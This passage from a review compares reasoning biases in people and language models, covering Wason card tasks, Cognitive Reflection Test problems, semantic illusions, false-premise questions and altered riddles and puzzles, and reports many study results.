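Lampinen and colleagues wrote roughly a dozen each of realistic, arbitrary and nonsense rules, keeping the logical form fixed as they had for syllogisms. Each realistic rule came with a sentence of context, such as an airline worker checking that passengers travelling outside the US have shown a passport. Arbitrary rules joined unrelated things, such as "if the cards have a plural word then they must have a positive emotion", with cards showing "crises", "dog", "happiness" and "anxiety". Nonsense rules used made-up words, as in "if the cards have less gluff, then they have more caft".

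People and models had to choose exactly two cards. There are six possible pairs, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. People did no better than that overall. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The published regressions imply that these people were right roughly 38% of the time on a typical realistic rule and 16% on an arbitrary one. For everyone else the figures were about 12% and 8%. Scores below chance mean that people were drawn to a particular wrong pair rather than guessing.

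Participants who took longer were more accurate, though this may be because they cared more or were better at logic. A 50p bonus for the right answer made little difference. People also spent about 12 seconds longer on average on realistic rules, perhaps partly because there was more to read, but they were still more accurate on those rules after Lampinen and colleagues controlled for time.

Realistic content significantly improved accuracy for people as a whole and for Chinchilla, the large PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The advantage was only marginally significant for the medium PaLM 2 and Flan-PaLM 2, whose accuracy varied widely from rule to rule. Models generally outperformed people, and two of the larger models beat chance even on arbitrary rules.

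Lampinen and colleagues also tested two sets of rules that help show why realistic rules were easier. The first set shuffled the parts of realistic rules, giving rules such as "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". Models stayed well above chance on these, and the PaLM 2 models did even better than on the originals. That resembles the schema theory's prediction that a requirement needn't be familiar to be easy. But models fell to around chance on the second set, in which the rules contradicted common sense. One rule, for instance, required skydivers to have a wetsuit, while one of the cards showed a parachute. This rule also has the form of a permission, so the form alone can't explain the advantage of realistic rules. People did poorly on both sets, which fits the schema theory badly.

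Adding five solved examples to the prompt noticeably improved Chinchilla's accuracy on realistic rules but helped less, if at all, on arbitrary ones, so the content effect grew. Chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its reasoning, worked better. In the journal version of the study, Lampinen and colleagues report that such a prompt could take a strong model from a large content effect to fairly high accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules. They compare this to fast and slow responses in people, but the comparison is loose because the slowest people improved mainly on realistic rules, where the models were already most accurate.

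### The errors are different

When people were wrong, they most often chose the two cards that matched the rule, the equivalent of D and 3. They also surprisingly often chose two cards from the same half of the rule, such as D and F. Models made both errors less often than people did, but were more likely to combine a number card with the F, the card on which the rule's condition is false. None of the five explanations of human choices predicts that combination for an abstract rule. Under the matching explanation, people skip the F because the rule doesn't name it, and under the information account, the F is the least useful card in the example above.

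The models' confidence on the card problems didn't follow the human pattern either. It was higher for realistic rules, but it was unrelated to how long people took to answer or to whether the models were right. On comparisons and syllogisms, the models had been less confident about problems that people answered slowly.

Models and people also differed on nonsense rules. The PaLM 2 models sometimes did as well on these as on realistic rules, while even people who answered slowly stayed near chance. The models may not have been reasoning by form alone, because the nonsense rules differed from the arbitrary ones in more than meaning. Their cards showed more or less of a named attribute, so "less gluff" appeared word for word in both the rule and the card, whereas an arbitrary rule required the extra step of recognising that "crises" is a plural word. When Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla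 on this step separately, it did about equally well for every kind of rule, but the words "more" and "less" may still have made the whole problem easier to follow.

The scoring method limits what we can conclude from the models' errors. The results above use the same correction to the answers' likelihoods as the syllogism results. Without it, Chinchilla did worse, but the large PaLM 2 scored above 75% on every kind of rule, including arbitrary and nonsense ones. The errors also changed, and in some cases became more like people's. Every model that beat chance did better on realistic rules with or without the correction, so that finding is much firmer than the preference for the F.

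The answer format affected the human errors too. A third of Wason's students had wanted to turn only the D, and here anyone with that preference had to add a second card, which may explain some of the strange pairs. People also clicked cards one at a time and could revise their choice before continuing, while a model had to commit to both cards in one sentence.

### Obligations and facts in newer models

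Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, tested earlier, fairly small models and found that they tended to do better on social rules, though by less than the researchers would have expected of people. By August 2025, leading models had nearly mastered at least one realistic rule. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, used a version of the passport rule in English, Hebrew and Russian. Gemini 2.5 Flash was always right, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right more than 90% of the time in each language. The 169 people tested scored between 19% and 49%, so a realistic rule does not reliably make the task easy for people. GPT-4o scored about 85% in English but 45% in Russian, although the logic was the same. The study did not include an arbitrary rule, so it can't show whether content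 still matters.

Abe and colleagues made that comparison with 80 rules of obligation or prohibition and 80 rules of fact. They let models choose any number of cards and counted an answer as correct only if it contained both necessary cards and no others. All nine models did better on rules of obligation or prohibition than on rules of fact, with every type of prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models when the prompt contained no solved examples.

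| Model | Reasoning model | Obligations | Facts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | yes | 67.5 | 40.0 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | yes | 100 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 97.5 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 98.8 | 60.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 77.5 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 62.5 | 52.5 | 10.0 |

Reasoning models therefore still do much better on rules about obligations than on rules about facts. This is surprising because, on the syllogisms, belief made almost no difference to Qwen3-14B once it wrote out its reasoning. Chain of thought even widened the gap for Llama 3.3, whose score rose to 83.8% on obligations and fell to 45.0% on facts.

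However, some of the gap may come from how Abe and colleagues worded the rules of fact. One rule was that every multiple of 3 has a musical instrument on its other side, with cards showing 9, 11, a violin and a bicycle. In the standard task, people are told that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, but the example prompt in Abe and colleagues' paper has no such statement. If the 11 could have a 9 on its back, it could break the rule, and a careful reader should turn it. On rules of fact without a "not", gpt-oss-120b added the equivalent of this card 40% of the time, but it never did so on obligations.

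A similar problem affects rules with a "not" in both halves. One such rule was that a card not showing a musical note does not have a feeling word on its back. For this rule, both gpt-oss models also turned the card showing "Fast". Abe and colleagues count this as an error, but "Fast" is not a musical note, so the rule, read literally, applies to it. On rules of this type, gpt-oss-120b turned the extra card 45% of the time. Since each type made up a quarter of the problems, these two choices could account for as much as 21 points of its 30-point gap. They explain less of the gap for Qwen3-14B, which didn't turn the equivalent of the 7 in 35% of cases on plain rules of fact, and that is a real failure of logic.

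The rules with a "not" also let Abe and colleagues separate matching from confirmation, and the errors mostly fitted matching. On rules about obligations, Llama 3.3 always picked the card that broke the second half of the rule when the rule named that card, but only 47.5% of the time when it didn't. So newer models can share the human habit of choosing the cards a rule names, although the models Lampinen and colleagues tested showed it less than people did.

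## Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer

On the card problems, researchers needed specially built rules to tell one shortcut from another. Trick questions make this easier, because whoever writes the question also chooses the tempting wrong answer. The best-known examples are the three problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball.

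The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which people get by subtracting 100 from 110. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. If the ball costs $x$ cents, the bat costs $x + 100$, so

$$x + (x + 100) = 110, \qquad 2x = 10, \qquad x = 5$$

The other two problems also have quick wrong answers. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? They take five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the pattern of the numbers suggests 100. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, when does it cover half the lake? It does so on day 47, one doubling earlier, but halving 48 gives the quick wrong answer of day 24.

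Psychologists call the tempting response the intuitive answer. Because it is specific, it helps distinguish bias from plain difficulty. Someone who answers 10 cents has probably followed the cue in the question, rather than simply getting the sum wrong like someone who answers 7 cents.

Semantic illusions are similar trick questions that require no arithmetic. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's.

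### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave both kinds of question to OpenAI's models in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, and later extended the study to GPT-4. Earlier researchers had used only Frederick's three problems, which were probably in the models' training text along with the solutions. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore used 150 new problems, 50 of each type, and 50 new illusions. One problem gives the combined price of a potato and a camera, and one illusion asks where on their bodies whales have gills.

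They sorted the answers into correct, intuitive and "atypical", which meant wrong in some other way. They also recruited 500 people online, gave each one question of every type, and excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help. On the reflection problems, the remaining people gave the correct answer 38% of the time and the intuitive answer 55%.

In one problem, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The question is when the cave was half full. GPT-1 answered "a lot". A small version of GPT-3 suggested about 10 days. GPT-3-davinci-003, the last GPT-3 model before ChatGPT, gave the intuitive answer of 30 days, and ChatGPT worked out the correct answer, 59.

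The full set of problems shows the same progression. The smallest models mostly gave atypical answers, while the davinci versions of GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer 70% to 90% of the time. The bias presumably grew as the models improved because a model must partly understand a question before its wording can mislead it. But ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 gave the intuitive answer only 15% of the time and was right 59% of the time. GPT-4 never gave the intuitive answer and was right on 96% of the problems.

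Some early successes were not evidence of correct reasoning. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models got 15% of the problems right, but nearly all of these were widget problems, where repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the correct answer.

The results for semantic illusions showed a similar pattern, but here Hagendorff and colleagues had to rule out ignorance as the cause of a wrong answer. One question was which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudi", they asked it separately where the church is, and counted the first answer as intuitive only if the model correctly answered Barcelona. Davinci-003 gave the intuitive answer to 72% of the illusions, and people did so for 64%. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly, compared with 26% for people. Hagendorff and colleagues describe the knowledge check only for the models, so some of the people may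 not have known the facts.

### What changed the models' answers

Davinci-003 answered the reflection problems with a short phrase or sentence. ChatGPT wrote out its working in 97% of answers with GPT-3.5 and about 85% with GPT-4. To test whether the working explained the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues prompted davinci-003 to write it out and stopped ChatGPT from doing so. The table shows the results alongside those for people, in per cent.

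| | Correct | Intuitive | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, question only | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| GPT-4, question only | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4, told to answer briefly without explaining | 88 | 10 | 2 |

(Hagendorff and colleagues give GPT-4's unaided score as 95% in some places and 96% in others.)

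The sentence about algebra made davinci-003 write out its reasoning every time. Its intuitive answers fell by 51 percentage points, but its correct answers rose by only 23, because the model often chose a poor method or made mistakes carrying it out. With the instruction, the model was much less biased but still wrong most of the time.

It was also a hint about which method to use. In a companion version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tried the more general prompt "Let's think step by step". With it, davinci-003 got 18% right and still gave the intuitive answer 71% of the time.

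Forbidding explanations did not significantly change GPT-3.5's accuracy, but it lowered GPT-4's by about seven points, and nearly all of GPT-4's errors were then intuitive answers. So GPT-4's immediate answers still contained a little of the bias, which writing out the reasoning removed. Accuracy rose by 90 points between davinci-003 and GPT-4, and 83 of those points remained when GPT-4 could not write out its reasoning, so most of the improvement came from better immediate answers. GPT-4's drop of about seven points is roughly as modest as the one De Neys cites for people who have to answer without much deliberation.

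Hagendorff and colleagues also improved GPT-3's immediate answers by putting solved problems of the same type in the prompt, each with only its answer. On widget problems, davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% correct after two examples. It needed seven examples to go from 12% to 92% on lily-pad problems, and 30 to go from 0% to 78% on bat-and-ball problems.

Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to the intuition that people develop after seeing many similar problems. But each type of problem has a formula. The answer to the widget problem is the time given in the question, the answer to the lily pad problem is the total number of days minus one, and the answer to the bat and ball problem is half the result of the tempting subtraction. A model that has learned the formula will solve every problem of that type, but may give a wrong answer to one that only looks similar.

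Illusions have no such formula, but ten or more solved examples still raised davinci-003's correct answers from 18% to over 64%, and a warning to look for invalid assumptions raised them to 54%. These gains are better evidence of a general change in how the model answered, although both prompts also revealed that the question probably contained a mistake. Hagendorff and colleagues do not report testing questions without mistakes under the same prompts, so the model may have become more likely to object to any question.

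Hagendorff and Fabi changed the problems instead. When they removed "more than" from the bat-and-ball problems, davinci-003 got all of them right, but the change also made the tempting subtraction correct, because the bat then costs 100 cents. They also changed one number in each widget problem, which broke up the "five, five, five" pattern, and davinci-003 got 86% right. The widget result is more informative because those problems are still about machines working in parallel.

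A model can therefore reach a consistent answer either by writing out its reasoning or by giving a better immediate answer. Hagendorff and colleagues regard immediate answers as a System 1 process even when they are correct, because the network makes a single pass for each word and has no internal notepad for reconsidering. If they are right, a model that correctly answers "5 cents" hasn't necessarily deliberated. People who answer correctly at once haven't necessarily deliberated either.

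### Had the models learned this type of question?

A model can still recognise the type of problem when new wording stops it from repeating a memorised answer. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might therefore come mostly from training on bat-and-ball problems, rather than from getting better at avoiding tempting answers in general.

Hagendorff and Fabi thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT specifically on these tests. But Hagendorff and colleagues think ChatGPT had probably seen enough similar problems in training to answer them intuitively, though they consider this a less likely explanation for the illusions, which vary much more. They also doubt that size was the cause, since OpenAI made GPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for chat. Training on human feedback is another possible cause, but OpenAI published too little for them to test it.

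The reply about the illusions is good. For the reflection problems, the concession accepts most of the objection, and later evidence also supports the objection. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 trick questions of 20 kinds. The models averaged 95% on questions about growth, which include the lily pad problem, and even the small GPT-4o Mini got 80%. Tang suggests that the classic examples had appeared many times in the models' training data.

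The models did much worse on traps with no famous version. In one question, someone must choose whether to walk or drive to return a rental car when the agency is across the street. The models averaged 40% on questions of this kind, and GPT-4o got none of them right. A general habit of checking the tempting answer should have helped with the car question as well as the lily pad one. Overall, GPT-4o scored 40%, while the newer models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (in its thinking mode) scored 71% and 80%. But each kind has only five questions, and Tang did not test people.

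*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from counterintuitive probability problems, where correct answers sometimes seemed to depend on familiar wording. A more direct test is to alter a famous puzzle so that its usual answer is wrong.

Psychologists have the same worry about people. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) describes a dispute over whether familiarity has weakened the Cognitive Reflection Test. Large studies found that scores still predict the same outcomes after people have seen the items repeatedly. This gives some reassurance to psychologists, who want to know how reflective a person is, but it doesn't help establish how a model reached its answer.

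### Reflection problems in 2026

By 2026, leading models answered almost all the reflection problems correctly, even with their thinking mode off. The most recent evidence comes from *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026), which also tested 473 adults on four items from a later version of the test and four newly assembled ones. One of the older items asks how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The tempting answer is 27, but a hole contains no dirt. On the new items, people gave the tempting wrong answer 41% of the time and another wrong answer 23% of the time.

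Weatherhead and colleagues tested whether models could stand in for people in experiments by having each model play hundreds of characters, some reflective and some not. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off, answered all eight questions correctly for every character. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with reasoning on and off, gave one intuitive but wrong answer in 2,400. The models were right even when playing an unreflective character gave them a reason to be wrong. However, eight questions is a small test, and up to a third of the participants had seen some of the "new" items before, so the models may have seen them too. The models may also have reasoned in their visible replies, as Qwen3-32B may have done on the syllogisms.

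Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did give intuitive answers when playing people, and switching thinking off removed most of these answers. Dual-process theory would predict the opposite, but here thinking probably helped the models play their parts. The errors they made in character were not much like human ones. Most characters got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, and their scores on the old and new items correlated at 0.88 or more, compared with 0.36 in people.

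*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of immediate answers. Jev is a model that gives a probability for each option on a list without writing any reasoning. On multiple-choice versions of Hagendorff's 150 problems, it chose the correct answer 99% of the time. It was also right on 96% of control versions, in which the intuitive answer is correct, so it had not merely learned to avoid tempting answers or to apply a formula to any question that resembles the bat-and-ball problem.

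Choosing from a list is easier than finding the answer, because Jev only has to check whether 5 cents fits the conditions. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when Hagendorff and Fabi gave davinci-003 multiple-choice versions, it chose the correct answer only 12% of the time and the intuitive one 73%. Jev may also have seen the problems in training, since they had been public for years.

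Jev did fall for tempting answers in other tests. Yang and colleagues had it play simple games in which the best move depends on what a rational opponent will do. When the move with the highest average payoff was the wrong one, Jev chose correctly only 33% of the time, no better than guessing. It could work out most of what it needed to choose correctly, but did not use it when choosing. When asked separately, it predicted the opponent's move 90% of the time, and when told the move, it nearly always responded correctly.

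Immediate correct answers can also come and go during training. For *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 variants of Frederick's problems and compared the probabilities that OLMo3, an open model, gave to the correct and intuitive answers at many points in its training. The 32-billion-parameter version repeatedly switched between favoring the correct answer and the intuitive one, even late in training. The 7-billion-parameter version mostly stuck to the intuitive answer on the bat-and-ball and lily-pad problems.

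Wen and colleagues call the correct answers System 2 thinking, but the model wrote no reasoning in either case, so the label describes the answer, not how the model reached it. These versions of OLMo3 had only learned to predict text, so a model can acquire correct immediate answers without training on human feedback, though this doesn't show how ChatGPT acquired them.

### False assumptions are harder to catch

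Early and smaller models often answered "two" to the Moses question, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) recounts. According to *MultiHoax* (2025), recent models easily handle simple questions with a false premise. But how well they do depends largely on what else the prompt asks for.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, presented falsehoods about 25 facts to Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. When a question assumed the falsehood and asked about something else, as the Moses question does, the model went along with the falsehood on 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it on only one to four facts.

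Context also changes how larger models respond to the same false claim. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine writing task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%.

It is less clear that the models were fooled. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that let an error pass may only have been following it. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, so the figures may overstate how often a single request would have this effect. Hagendorff and colleagues had already asked whether a model should interrupt a conversation to correct every small slip, given that people usually don't. These reasons for letting an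 error pass don't apply to the bat-and-ball problem, where the person asking wants the correct price.

Reasoning before answering helps only a little. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, compared six models with more reasoning and with less or none, using questions built from about 13,000 true and false claims. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Some of the gain came from a general shift towards disagreeing. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 67% on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones.

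Arena, a site that compares AI models, found even less benefit from reasoning on BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsensical questions in professional jargon. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered scores for several families of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions and GPT-5.4 rejected 48%, while the weakest models rejected 2%. A model that objected to every question would get full marks, but that can't explain why reasoning lowered some scores.

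Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. That would also explain why written reasoning helps more with the bat-and-ball problem than with the Ark question. Anyone who works through the prices with a 10-cent ball will get a total of 120 cents instead of 110, but someone can think for a long time about how many animals went on the Ark without checking who built it.

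## Familiar riddles and puzzles that have been altered

If a model solves a famous puzzle only by repeating a memorized answer, it should fail when someone changes the puzzle so that the memorized answer is wrong. How closely a question resembles a familiar one should not matter.

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with a goat behind it and offers the contestant the remaining door. The contestant should switch, because the first choice is right a third of the time and switching wins the other two thirds.

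*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* includes a version of the Monty Hall problem in which switching is wrong. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which a billionaire has lost and would pay a great deal to get back. The contestant can recognise this "golden sheep", but the host can't. The host opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

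If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one, because the only other unchosen door hides the car. If the contestant's door hides the car, the host could have revealed either sheep, so the chance of seeing the ordinary one was a half. The contestant's door can't hide the ordinary sheep. The probability that it hides the golden one is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

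and the contestant should stay. Several models from 2026 nevertheless recommended switching.

The models were almost perfect on most of the classic paradoxes, where the usual answer was still right, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the same logic appeared in a different story. Some models may have failed the golden sheep problem because it is hard, so alterations that make a puzzle trivial give clearer evidence.

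### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

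Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, with a one-sentence explanation. Another model judged whether each answer was correct, and whether the reasoning was literal or "inventive", meaning that it relied on a trick or an unusual reading. A person who coded 240 of the answers mostly agreed with it. Fascendini and colleagues also gave 100 adults at Princeton three genuine and three altered riddles each, with no time limit. The table shows the results in per cent. (The figures for individual models are regression estimates.)

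| | Correct, genuine | Correct, altered | Inventive, genuine | Inventive, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | 63.3 | 11.6 |
| All nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | 82.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 | 97.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 | 89.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 | 92.8 | 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 | 97.7 | 77.8 |

The models reasoned inventively less often on altered riddles than on genuine ones, but they still did so about half the time on the altered riddles, where a literal reading was enough. People adjusted much more to the change. They typically made the opposite mistake, with 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles coming from reading the question literally.

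It may be unfair to call the models' behaviour a mistake, because questions that sound like riddles usually have a trick, and "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically reasonable, but reply that the models are still not checking whether this particular question has one. Their scoring also allows for inventive answers that fit the altered text, for example that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday. Even so, judging by the published figures, about nine in ten of the inventive answers to altered riddles were wrong. One altered riddle asks what has keys and can open locks, which rules out the original answer, a piano.

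To test whether the models remembered the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

However, a model can remember a riddle without making the error. Opus and Gemini remembered equally many, yet Opus looked for a trick in 78% of the altered riddles and Gemini in 3%. Gemini may have had the advantage of reasoning before it replied. Fascendini and colleagues say that no model had its thinking mode switched on, but they left most settings unchanged, and Google's Pro models reason before replying by default. That can't be the whole explanation, because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro has the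 same default and got only 48% of the altered riddles right.

### Hard puzzles made easy

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made similar changes to 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles and called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

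They can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For one colour to take over, the other two counts must both reach zero, so the difference between them must be a multiple of three from the start. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of three.

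The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by working through the argument about multiples of three and finding no contradiction, and its answer left out the obvious pairing.

All ten models that Malek and colleagues tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3, which scored highest on the easy versions, from 87.6% to 74.2%. The solutions often contained material from the original puzzle. GPT-4o wrongly gave almost exactly the original solution on 31 of the 97 easy versions, and o1 did so on 22.

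The models might have failed because they are bad at simple questions of this kind, or because the resemblance to a famous puzzle misled them. To find out which, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the unpuzzles in a different setting with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans, of whom 31 support Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. When fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. A model that can't do the reasoning should fail with fans as well as chameleons, so a model that fails only with chameleons was misled by the familiar setting. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the nine models tested this way.

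| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models did better on the retold versions, by about 11 points on average. So the familiar setting had kept them from solving some problems that they were able to solve. For o3 the gain is only about three puzzles, but it is unlikely that all nine models would improve by chance.

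The familiar setting explains only part of the failure. GPT-4o missed almost half of the unpuzzles even when they were retold in a new setting, although their answers were supposed to be obvious. A model may still recognise a retold puzzle, as some of the stronger models did with the disguised probability problems. The answers to other unpuzzles may be less obvious than their writers thought. Scores for people would help to settle this, but Malek and colleagues did not report any.

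### Changing the question to fit the answer

Models sometimes notice the alteration and explain it away. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations of 25 classic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL* and tested 11 models on them. In one classic, a condemned man has to choose between a room of raging fires, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. He should choose the lions, which must be dead. In the variation, the lions haven't eaten for three days and the fires are in a fireplace. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still chose the lions, and claimed that lions would be dead, or too weak to be dangerous, after three days without food.

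In another variation, three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. Since they all go the same way, they never collide. The models gave the classic answer, a 75% chance of a collision, which assumes that each ant chooses its direction at random. One explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a fairly sensible correction to an awkward sentence, and a person might make it too.

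Perhaps the models treat the alterations as typing errors and answer the question the user seems to have meant. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with 158 pairs of mostly elementary problems in Chinese. In one pair, two cars set out from cities 300 km apart, and the problem is to find when they will meet. They drive towards each other in the original, but in opposite directions in the altered version, so they never meet. Models scored about 52 points lower on the altered problems. When Yan and colleagues told them that the problems contained no mistakes and to follow the literal wording, the gap shrank only to 47 points. Guessing at typing errors therefore seems to explain little of the failure, unless the models still treated the alterations as errors despite the assurance.

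*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest case of a model overriding a plain statement. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, each pair produces another pair every month once it is mature, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Jang and colleagues made the initial pair "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A model that did not reason at length got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, took the phrase to mean "temporarily infertile", and calculated the Fibonacci numbers.

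This puzzle belongs to PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 altered puzzles based on ten well-known ideas. Qwen3-32B solved 67.7% of them with thinking off and 37.2% with thinking on. Jang and colleagues also had another model check whether the early part of each answer reflected the conditions in the question. With thinking on, 96% of Qwen's answers did, so its wrong answers usually started from the altered conditions and departed from them later. Thinking did not lower every model's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, beat the ordinary model that Jang and colleagues paired it with.

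Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, in which they told models to read the puzzle twice, work through it step by step, check the answer against the question, and avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in five open models, but the best of them, a small Qwen model, still reached only 56%. Without this prompt, o3 had scored 60%, the highest of the closed models. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that models do much worse than people on these puzzles, but they give no figure for human accuracy. The people in their study graded the models' answers.

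### Is it habit or memory?

A habit can keep people from seeing a simpler solution, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, or mental set. According to *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023), Abraham Luchins first demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about measuring water with three jars. To measure out 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, people can fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. After several problems that need this method, they get jars of 23, 49 and 3 and have to measure out 20. Many people use the same method, which still works, although they could fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3.

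A model that works through Fibonacci numbers for infertile rabbits looks similar to the people in the jar experiment, but it may be retrieving the answer to one particular text. The people have learned a method that they can apply to jars they have never seen.

If models are recalling texts, their wrong answers should mostly be the original answers, and they should fail mainly on altered versions of puzzles they have seen. If they have a general habit of looking for tricks, they should also invent tricks for new questions that only sound like riddles. The existing evidence suggests that recall is at least a large part of the cause. Models did worse on altered riddles whose originals they remembered better, and they often answered unpuzzles by repeating the original solutions almost exactly. However, these experiments all altered existing puzzles, so they can't rule out that models also have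 a general habit of looking for tricks.

Another test creates the habit within the prompt, using problems the model can't have memorised. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tried something close to this with sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where cancelling the sevens leaves 5 + 9. They gave three models these sums either alone or after sums without this shortcut. Seeing the sums without the shortcut first mostly improved accuracy or left it unchanged, and it did not make the models use more steps. Asking for written reasoning increased the steps, which Haq and colleagues interpret as a mental set, but the models may just have been showing their working as asked. With only six sums of each kind, the experiment is too small to show that models don't form such habits.

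The comparison with people needs a better test too. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, but that removed only 8 of 600. Nearly everyone was new to the riddles and so had no remembered answer to interfere with their reasoning. The question about Moses and the Ark is a closer match, because most people already know the original story. To compare people and models fairly, researchers could teach people the 30 original riddles and test them on the altered ones some days later.

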